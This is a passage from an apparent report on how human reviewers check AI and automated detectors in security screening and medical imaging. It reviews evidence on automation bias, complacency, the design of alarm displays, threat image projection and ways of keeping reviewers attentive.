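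Any alarm threshold implicitly puts a price on a missed bomb or tumour, though people find it hard to name one. If finding one more target takes 290 searches at two minutes each, it uses nearly ten hours of staff time. A manager can usually say whether that is worthwhile without naming a price. An operator who looks for several kinds of target needs a separate answer for each, since a bomb justifies more searches than a penknife.

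Overall accuracy, the share of all items that a machine classifies correctly, doesn't help with this decision because it counts misses and false alarms equally. In the invented example, the first machine is 90% accurate, but a machine that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate and find nothing. Similarly, among the detectors that Huegli and colleagues simulated, with explosives in 9% of images, the one that found 21% of the explosives would be about 88% accurate, while the one that found 86% would be about 81% accurate. Huegli and colleagues recommend judging a detector by its sensitivity and positive predictive value instead.

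Staffing also limits how low the threshold can be set. The National Academies describe a US certification test for explosives detectors that required a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate and a throughput of at least 450 bags an hour. At that speed, a false alarm rate of 20% produces 90 needless searches an hour. At two minutes each, these searches occupy three officers full time, while a rate of 5% occupies one officer for about 45 minutes of each hour. If only one officer is available at the higher rate, alarmed bags pile up, and the officer has to rush the searches or let some bags through unsearched. The operator should then add staff or a second machine, or raise the threshold and state how many more targets the machine will miss.

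## Showing the machine's findings to the reviewer

After setting the alarm threshold, the operator must decide what appears on the reviewer's screen. The machine can draw a frame around a suspicious object or give a verdict on the whole item, with or without a percentage or an explanation, before or after the reviewer answers. All these choices affect how often reviewers follow the machine, but it is much harder to get them to follow it only when it is right.

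### A frame around the wrong object

A frame shortens the search because people look at the framed area first. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites experiments in which such marks held people's attention even when the experimenters told them to ignore the marks. The frame helps when the target is inside it. But a machine can also produce a *miscue*, a mark that misses the target in an item that contains one. For example, an explosives detector might frame a block of cheese in a bag that also holds a knife.

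Huegli and colleagues measured the effect of miscues in a 2025 experiment. They analysed the answers of 99 professional screeners, each of whom inspected 534 X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%. It also raised 32 false alarms, a rate of 7%. The three groups of screeners differed only in where those 32 alarms fell.

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on the 32 bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on the 32 bags with a knife | Bombs found |
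|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

The small differences for bombs could be due to chance. For knives, hit rates differed by about eight percentage points across the groups, and both groups with miscues found fewer knives than the group without miscues. The differences were smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise. Response times were similar in all three groups, so the screeners who missed more knives had not worked faster.

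Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who examine a frame and dismiss it may then stop searching. This is plausible, but the experiment had no eye-tracking to confirm it. If they are right, the average loss of eight points understates the harm of a single miscue, because only half the knives in the miscues-only group had a frame elsewhere in the image. The loss on those bags would be about twice as large.

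The result for the group with both kinds of error is harder to explain. Only a quarter of its knives had a miscue, yet it found no more of them than the miscues-only group. Huegli and colleagues think that screeners who saw only miscues learned to treat a wrong alarm as a sign of another weapon, while those who saw both kinds of error could not. The mixed group may also have had slightly weaker screeners by chance, since it had the lowest hit rate for bombs too.

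Huegli and colleagues again recommend sending every alarmed bag for a further search, but this deals with miscues only if the officer looks for every kind of prohibited item. A chemical test of the framed object would clear the cheese but miss the knife. The same problem arises in mammography. When arbitrators in the British study by Warren and colleagues overruled correct AI recalls, the AI had often marked the wrong part of the breast. In these cases the woman had cancer, but an arbitrator who judged only the mark would have been right to reject it. Reviewers therefore need an instruction to search the rest of the item after they dismiss a mark.

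### A verdict for the whole item

One way to avoid miscues is to show no location. Patterson and Kunar tested this with students, who looked for cancer in 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancerous mass pasted in. A message beside the image showed whether the machine had flagged it. The machine flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 normal ones, so it was right for two thirds of each group.

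Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments, each with 36 to 39 students, in which they varied the wording of a message and how often it appeared. Flagged images carried either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In two of the experiments, the other images carried no message. In the remaining two, they carried "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Removing the frame did not stop students from relying too much on the machine. Overall, they missed more cancers when the machine had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a normal image. Putting a message on every image increased misses and widened the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers. Definite wording also widened that gap, but the students who saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers overall. False alarms did not differ significantly between the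 four versions.

The machine's hit rate may explain why the definite message did best despite encouraging reliance. The machine flagged twice as many cancers as it missed, so students who followed it closely could gain more than they lost. The same wording might do harm with a machine that missed most cancers.

The evidence on wording is fairly weak. Each experiment used different students, and none worked without the machine for comparison. When only flagged images carried a message, "Cancer Likely", students missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar cannot explain. The result for messages on every image is more convincing because it combines both wordings. It also fits the German screening study, in which radiologists spent about half as long on examinations that the AI had tagged "normal". An operator should leave unflagged items unmarked rather than label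 them "clear", although reviewers can still learn to treat an unmarked item as clear.

### Wrong advice to experts

Specialists should be better than students at rejecting bad advice. The usual benchmark is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

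| Radiologists' experience | Correct category after a correct suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice, so it overstates the harm. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate may not have inflated the effect, though, because radiologists who see many errors have more reason to be sceptical.

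Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of cancers the AI failed to flag. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Because the readers saw the same cases both ways, the difficulty of those cancers cannot explain the drop. The study was small and included many AI errors by design, but it provides the comparison missing from the experiment with bombs in packed bags.

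*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested real software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false mark, usually on a normal loop or branch of an artery.

The false marks mainly affected the three inexperienced radiologists. They rated 63% of the falsely marked places as certainly normal without the software, but only 23% with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false marks they saw, up from nine. The moderately experienced radiologists changed less, and the very experienced ones did not become more suspicious overall.

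The software also helped the inexperienced radiologists most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, but the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. Hiding the marks from these readers would reduce needless follow-up, but they would miss more aneurysms. Keeping the marks and having an experienced colleague check the follow-up recommendations might work better.

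Experience protected readers much more here than in the mammography experiment, and the reason is unclear. Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level, so chance may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ in how easily a reader can check the advice. A radiologist can follow a suspected aneurysm from slice to slice and see that it is only a loop of artery, but can check a BI-RADS category only by judging the whole mammogram again. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI has improved doctors' detection of cancers and polyps more clearly than their open-ended diagnosis. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is a good reason to show what a reviewer needs for a check, such as a second camera angle or an earlier scan, next to the machine's mark.

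A mark can also change a reviewer's decision without convincing them. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Improving the display would not remove that pressure.

### Heatmaps and percentages

A *heatmap* colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the machine's answer. Developers hope that a reviewer who sees the machine responding to the wrong area will reject the answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared heatmaps with plain verdicts. The 94 participants (54 students and 40 qualified radiographers) each received three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. They judged the images first without AI help, then with a heatmap, and finally with a verdict such as "pathology" and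 the AI's confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52% | 53% | 61% |
| AI right | 49% | 49% | 63% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Abnormality present | 63% | 59% | 70% |

The heatmap did not improve accuracy, and it made participants worse at recognising abnormalities. The AI's verdict helped when it was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points among students and four among qualified radiographers.

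The comparison somewhat favours the verdict, because it always came last, after participants had already looked at the images several times. Many participants also used a phone rather than a diagnostic screen, which may explain why their unaided accuracy was close to chance. The experiment is better evidence that heatmaps do not reveal the machine's errors than of exactly how much a verdict helps.

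A percentage can be badly wrong, even though it seems more informative than a bare verdict. On one examination with an abnormality, the AI gave its incorrect answer a confidence of 99.3%. A percentage can also mislead if the developer calculated it at the wrong prevalence because, like a positive predictive value, it depends on how common targets are. A figure of 90% from a test set in which half the items contain targets should fall to 0.9% when only one item in 1,000 does, but the screen would still show 90%. Before displaying a percentage, an operator should have the supplier recalculate it for the prevalence in use.

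### When an explanation persuades too well

Language models can now explain a verdict in fluent prose. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested such explanations on 623 members of the public, who each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of them. Everyone saw its verdict and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

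Xu and colleagues report how much the AI raised accuracy when it was right (*g*) and lowered it when it was wrong (*l*). If the AI is right on a share *a* of the items, then

net change = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

The net change is zero when *a* = *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*). Below that accuracy, showing people the AI's answer does more harm than good. The last column gives this break-even point for each display.

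| Display | AI right (percentage points) | AI wrong (percentage points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The explanations made the AI's advice help more when it was right and hurt more when it was wrong, but they hardly changed how accurate the AI had to be to help overall. In the experiment the AI was right 83% of the time, so the written explanation produced a larger net gain than the plain verdict, 7.7 points compared with 4.8. If the AI had been right half the time and people had reacted the same way, the written explanation would have lowered their accuracy by about four points and the plain verdict by about three.

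This matters when targets are rare, because most alarms are then false and an explanation attached to each alarm would usually support a wrong answer. Explanations could still be worthwhile where a miss is far worse than a needless search. But an operator who wants reviewers to act on more alarms can require a search without having to persuade them.

Doctors seemed to cope better with wrong advice. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice with a written explanation did not make them less accurate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study, attributes this to clinical experience, since medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. However, the physicians' accuracy without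 the AI was so low that wrong advice could not have reduced it much.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. They also rated whether the sources it cited supported its answer. When they judged that the sources did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate its sources as supporting it.

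The best result for explanations comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The average of sensitivity and specificity for 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI advice alone to 82.7% with added explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The benefit is real but small, and the average combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues looked at wrong advice directly. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. An operator should therefore test any explanation on items where the machine is wrong before giving it to reviewers.

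### Answering before seeing the machine's output

If the machine's answer influences people before they have formed their own, an obvious remedy is to make them answer first. Xu and colleagues assigned participants to see the AI's suggestion either before or after giving their own answer. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI adds that physicians deferred particularly strongly when a written explanation came first. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people found more cancers when they searched a mammogram before the marks appeared than when the marks were there from the start.

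A trial published in November 2026 is the strongest evidence against relying on this remedy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe all the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

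Schlicker and colleagues told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a graph from a different recording than the sound, as an additional sign that something was wrong.

The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. There is no sign of the expected benefit from answering first, but this does not establish that it is harmful. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap of that size between two groups of 24 could be due to chance.

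Participants classified the sounds before seeing the AI's answers, as intended. The accuracy of these initial answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so participants could still classify the sounds when the AI could not. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the participants who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

Participants who answered first also lost confidence in their unaided answers, even though their accuracy held up. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement rather than the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed changes in the system.

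*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports a similar failure to learn from experience. An AI wrongly classified some patients as more sensitive to a treatment than others. Doctors gave the treatment to those patients more often and judged it more effective for them, although they could see that all patients recovered at the same rate. They did so even in a second experiment, where the treatment had no effect on anyone. The heart-sound participants had less to learn from, because they weren't told whether their answers were right. Most sensor reviewers are in the same position, since nobody tells them when they have missed a target.

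The experiments differ too much to show why answering first helped in one and not in another. The AI in the skin study was wrong on about one case in six, while the one in the heart-sound trial eventually failed on every case. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. The order may matter less when the advice is good. Answering twice also takes time, and reviewers who know that the machine's answer is coming may rush their own.

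Whether reviewers can withdraw their first answer probably matters more than when they give it. Participants in the heart-sound trial could withdraw a correct answer without consequence. In Germany's PRAIM study, by contrast, the AI's warning appeared only after the radiologist had cleared an examination, so it could add a suspicion but not remove one. Other operations could copy this with a rule that a reviewer who flags an item before seeing the machine's output cannot clear it afterwards without a second person.

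Suppose that a reviewer alone finds 70 of 100 targets, the machine misses 10, and their errors are independent. The reviewer will find seven of those ten. If reviewers can withdraw their answers when the machine disagrees, and do so half the time, three or four of the seven are lost. The rule keeps them, although the second person must also examine the harmless items whose flags the reviewer would have withdrawn. Recording both answers also lets the operator count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one.

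### A warning beside the advice

Another approach is to leave the machine's answer visible and tell the reviewer when to doubt it. Training alone does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan, which Sánchez also reviews. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language model advice with planted errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without the errors. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

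Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted serious errors, this time in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

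This is encouraging, but the traffic light may have done more than make the doctors pay attention. Its rating was the average from three other language models, so the doctors also got a second opinion on each recommendation. If the light was red when ChatGPT was wrong, a doctor could do better by following the light without thinking more carefully. A further trial could separate these effects by giving one group only a general warning and another only the ratings.

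The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to detect than models' natural errors. If all four models had learned the same mistake, the light would be green when a doctor most needed a warning. An operator should check the ratings on the machine's real errors, including those on rare types of target. If the ratings are reliable, the operator can use them to send doubtful items directly to a second reviewer, rather than relying on the first reviewer to notice the colour.

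Showing the AI's overall accuracy is a weaker safeguard than showing a rating for each case. The 96% accuracy figure in the heart-sound trial described the AI's performance before it began to fail, and may have encouraged people to trust the AI for too long. An operator who displays such a figure should base it on recent work at the same site, and show misses and false alarms separately.

### Is it really automation bias?

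People also follow wrong information from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. If that result generalizes, "automation bias" is a misleading name for an ordinary habit of taking advice, and studies that test only a machine's advice cannot show that people follow it because it comes from a machine.

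To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give reviewers identical advice at the same moment and in the same format, changing only its supposed source. They would also have to give both sources the same record of past accuracy, because trusting a machine more is reasonable if it has been right more often. A group without advice would show how many errors reviewers make on their own.

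For numerical judgements, researchers can measure a source's influence as the *weight of advice*:

*W* = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, receives advice of 60% and settles on 50%, then *W* = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

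A high weight is not necessarily a bias. Suppose that the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and average out to zero, with standard deviations σₚ and σₐ. The final answer then has an error variance of (1 − *W*)²σₚ² + *W*²σₐ², which is smallest when

*W* = σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σₐ²)

If the person and the machine are equally accurate, the best weight for the machine's advice is 0.5. If the machine's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 0.8, so a person who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 is using it too little.

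*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) applied this approach to 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimate did, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. Experts who had been right alone gave a wrong final answer after a wrong AI estimate at a rate of about 7%. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of these reversals may reflect the normal inconsistency of people judging the same image twice.

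Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general, and 0.54 for family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. This difference does not by itself show a special deference to machines, because the figures come from different tasks and advisers, and the family doctors may have had better advice. Settling the question would require presenting the same advice under a human label and an AI label, with equal records of accuracy. A higher weight for the AI label would be evidence of a bias towards automation, while equal weights would point to advice-taking in general.

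Such an experiment would still leave out cases where the machine marks nothing. Sensor reviewers miss targets that the machine did not mark, and then they have no wrong statement to follow. Researchers would have to compare how much of an image reviewers search after a machine has left it unmarked with how much they search after a colleague has. Cymek's experiments come close but included no machine. In them, people who saw a partner's marks spent less time on each image than those who went first.

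The cause of the deference matters more to an operator than its name, because the remedy depends on the cause. If people defer specifically to machines, presenting the machine as less authoritative might help, as might showing the reviewer a second human reader's answer. If they defer to any confident adviser, showing a human's answer would create the same problem, and the reviewer should give a first answer before seeing either. Even if people trust machines and colleagues equally, machine advice carries an additional risk, because a faulty machine can give the same wrong answer to every reviewer who uses it, while a colleague's mistake affects only the items that colleague has seen.

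## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

A reviewer who checks a machine carefully at first may check it less after it has given thousands of correct answers, and may lose some of the skill needed to check it well. Operators try to prevent this with planted targets, feedback, breaks and practice without the machine. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and much of it comes from studies of students searching for letters rather than reviewers at work.

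### Missing the failures of a steady machine

The classic experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constantly high or constantly low for some participants through four 30-minute sessions, while for the others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

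After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. Some people in the constant group had automation that performed poorly throughout, so people may stop watching a machine because it is predictable as well as because it performs well.

When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automated routine's reliability varied. They were therefore able to see the failures, but missed them when steering and fuel management took their attention. An operator can apply this result by not giving reviewers a radio to answer or a log to fill in while they check a machine. Even with a single task, though, a reviewer who watches a quiet display for hours may lose attention, as Mackworth's radar operators did.

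Varying the machine's reliability on purpose is not a practical remedy, as it would mean running a worse machine half the time.

### When checking rarely is sensible

A reviewer can miss failures without being careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling people complacent blames them for not detecting signals, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They argued that someone with limited attention and several things to watch should look most often at whatever is most likely to need action. A reliable machine seldom needs action, so even a person who follows the best possible schedule will be looking elsewhere during some of its failures.

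The calculation is the same as for deciding whether to search an item, except that a check can fail to reveal the machine's mistake. If *p* is the probability that the machine has wrongly cleared an item, *h* the probability that a check would reveal this, and *M* and *C* the costs of a missed target and of a check, then checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × *M* > *C*

In the earlier example of a machine with a low alarm threshold, about one in 9,000 of the items without an alarm contained a target. If a reviewer would find 70% of those targets and needs 20 seconds for each item, finding one takes about 13,000 checks, or 71 hours of work. That much work is reasonable to find a bomb but absurd to find a penknife. A reviewer who checks every fifth item without an alarm will miss at least four fifths of the targets the machine missed, on average, and whether this is complacent depends entirely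 on what the target is.

An operator therefore can't judge whether a reviewer is complacent from the detection rate alone. The operator also has to know how often the machine fails on that kind of item, how much effort a check takes, how much harm a miss does, what else the reviewer had to do, and how often the reviewer actually checked. The operator should also set the value of *M*, because reviewers who haven't been told it will use their own.

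*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to apply this standard and reports a result that fits poorly with the complacency explanation. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. By this measure, people in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have. However, they became more efficient over time, while growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Under the model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. That conflicts with the simple calculation above, so the finding about complacency probably depends on how the model assigns penalties.

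### Looking without noticing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a later experiment in which 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and control the system by hand until the repair was finished. One group worked alone, and the other three had an aid that named the fault. In one of these three groups the aid also listed the necessary actions, and in another it carried them out once the student approved. Gauges and graphs stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

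The researchers told students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and one incorrectly. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the mistake, and Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Earlier in the session, while the aid was still right, the two groups had spent equally long on each reading, and nothing in the record of their checks up to that point would have identified the students who later missed the mistake.

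This limits what an operator can learn from software that logs whether a reviewer opened an image or zoomed in on it. The logs can show that a reviewer skipped a check, but not that a reviewer who clicked actually checked the image. The students gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but continued to open about 94% of the necessary ones, which also fits Moray and Inagaki's view better than the usual picture of growing neglect.

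In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures changed how people checked it more than a run of correct answers did. They also describe earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnosis without a proper check. The students in the 2012 experiment had received a warning but had practised only with correct diagnoses. Reviewers should therefore see real examples of the machine's mistakes during training. How long the benefit lasts is unknown, and a reviewer who has seen only one kind of failure may look only for that kind.

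### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports can keep showing screeners targets after training by using *threat image projection*, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message appears when the screener finds or misses the fictional threat, and also when the screener flags a bag with no fictional threat, since that bag may contain a real one.

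Threat image projection is meant to make targets less rare, give screeners feedback, and measure how many targets they find. The evidence is strongest for measurement. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites a finding that screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

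A single month's score is a rough guide, though. In the four-month airport study described earlier, screeners in the long-session group each saw 287 projected threats on average, or about 72 a month. A screener who finds 88% of them in the long run would still score between about 80% and 96% in most months because of chance. An operator who retrains everyone who scores below 85% in a month would therefore retrain many competent people.

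It is much less certain whether projection helps screeners find more real weapons, because real weapons are too rare for an airport to count the misses. Targets also remain fairly rare with projection. In that airport study, projected threats appeared in about 2% of the images.

The inserted threats must look real, but many do not. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correcting for how the images were chosen, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Among threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% had such a flaw, compared with 8% of those projected into a bag or suitcase.

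Screeners who learn to spot flaws in the projected images can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The airport's average hit rate on projected threats was 88%. If screeners found every one of the 34% that looked unrealistic, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be (88 − 34) ÷ 66, or about 82%. The true difference could be smaller, since screeners presumably missed some unrealistic images too. But real threats may be harder to detect than even the realistic projections, and screeners who seldom see a real bomb cannot always tell whether an image of one is realistic.

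Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more of the threats into packed bags, while leaving some in trays so that screeners do not stop looking there. Staff can also prepare and inspect whole images in advance, but this works only where the screener cannot see the actual bag, as in a remote room. In AI-assisted review, the system should insert the threat before the detection software analyses the image. If it inserts a gun afterwards, the gun appears without the frame that the software would normally draw around it, and the missing frame may reveal the test or lead screeners to distrust the software.

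### Probe trials

Other ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect have mostly disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make their search more thorough. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall, but the effect remained. Asking people to pick the object that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but they then picked something on every empty display. The effect returned when they had to decide whether their choice was really a target.

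Becker and colleagues tested whether extra targets would work better. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among slightly distorted Ls in displays of 12 letters. Each student completed an ordinary block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra displays. One group saw the extra displays together in the middle of the block, and half of them contained a T. The other group saw them scattered through the block as *probe trials*, all of which contained a T. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T and, if so, where.

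Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students did not simply say "yes" more often. They also spent longer on displays without a target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

In the later experiments, when students looked for both a T and an O, probes helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye-tracking indicated that the probes drew students' gaze towards objects that shared features with the probed target. The probes did not make students inspect more objects or accept weaker evidence. An airport that inserts mostly images of guns should therefore not expect its screeners to get better at finding ceramic knives. The inserted threats need to cover every important type, with extra examples of those that reviewers miss most.

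The high rate of probes is another problem. With the probes included, 75 of 300 displays contained a target, so prevalence rose from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in work where real targets are almost absent, an operator would have to insert one probe for every three real items. At the 2% typical of threat image projection, the benefit may be much smaller, but these experiments do not show by how much.

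### Why feedback can make things worse

In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues found signs that probes make people more careful by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. This helps explain why feedback can have the opposite effect in ordinary work. Caruso and colleagues cite two very similar studies, published in 2007 and 2009, only one of which gave people feedback after every trial. The people with feedback required more evidence before reporting rare targets, and missed more of them.

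In experiments that resemble real work, as in the labelling contests on DiagnosUs, the effect of feedback seems to depend on how common targets are among the items it covers. Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment on road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. In another, both novices and experts became stricter about identifying rare cancerous blood cells with feedback, but not without it.

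Threat image projection already avoids some of the feedback that may teach screeners to flag less. Screeners get a message about each projected threat but none when they correctly clear an ordinary bag. Adding a green tick for each correct clearance could undo part of the benefit. Messages about alarms on bags without a projected threat need similar care, because a long series of them may also teach screeners to flag less.

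### Motivation and false feedback

Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation instead of their expectations. In the first of five experiments, 60 people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass pasted in. After each of the first four blocks, the researchers told some participants that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. They told others that they were missing about 16.5%. The researchers made up both of these individual miss rates. A third group received no feedback.

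| Intervention | Images | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| False message that the person missed more than most | Mammograms | Fewer misses, more false alarms |
| False message that the person missed fewer than most | Mammograms | No clear change |
| False messages about both misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No fewer misses, more false alarms |
| Signing a pledge to do one's best | Letters | Smaller low-prevalence effect |
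| Signing a pledge to do one's best | Mammograms | No reduction |
| Information stressing the medical importance of the task | Mammograms | Fewer misses |

The discouraging message made people more willing to report cancer, but no better at telling it from healthy tissue. An operator can get the same effect without lying by asking reviewers to flag more. Reviewers who discover a lie may also stop believing honest feedback, a harm that a short experiment cannot detect.

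Stressing why the work matters is easy and harmless, but radiologists already know that cancer is serious. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the pledge may have helped only in letter searches because searching for cancer is motivating in itself. If so, such measures may do more for people who check fruit on a conveyor belt than for radiologists or security screeners. Each group had only about 20 people, and none of the experiments followed them for weeks, after which they may stop noticing a pledge or a reminder.

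### Breaks, rotation and pace

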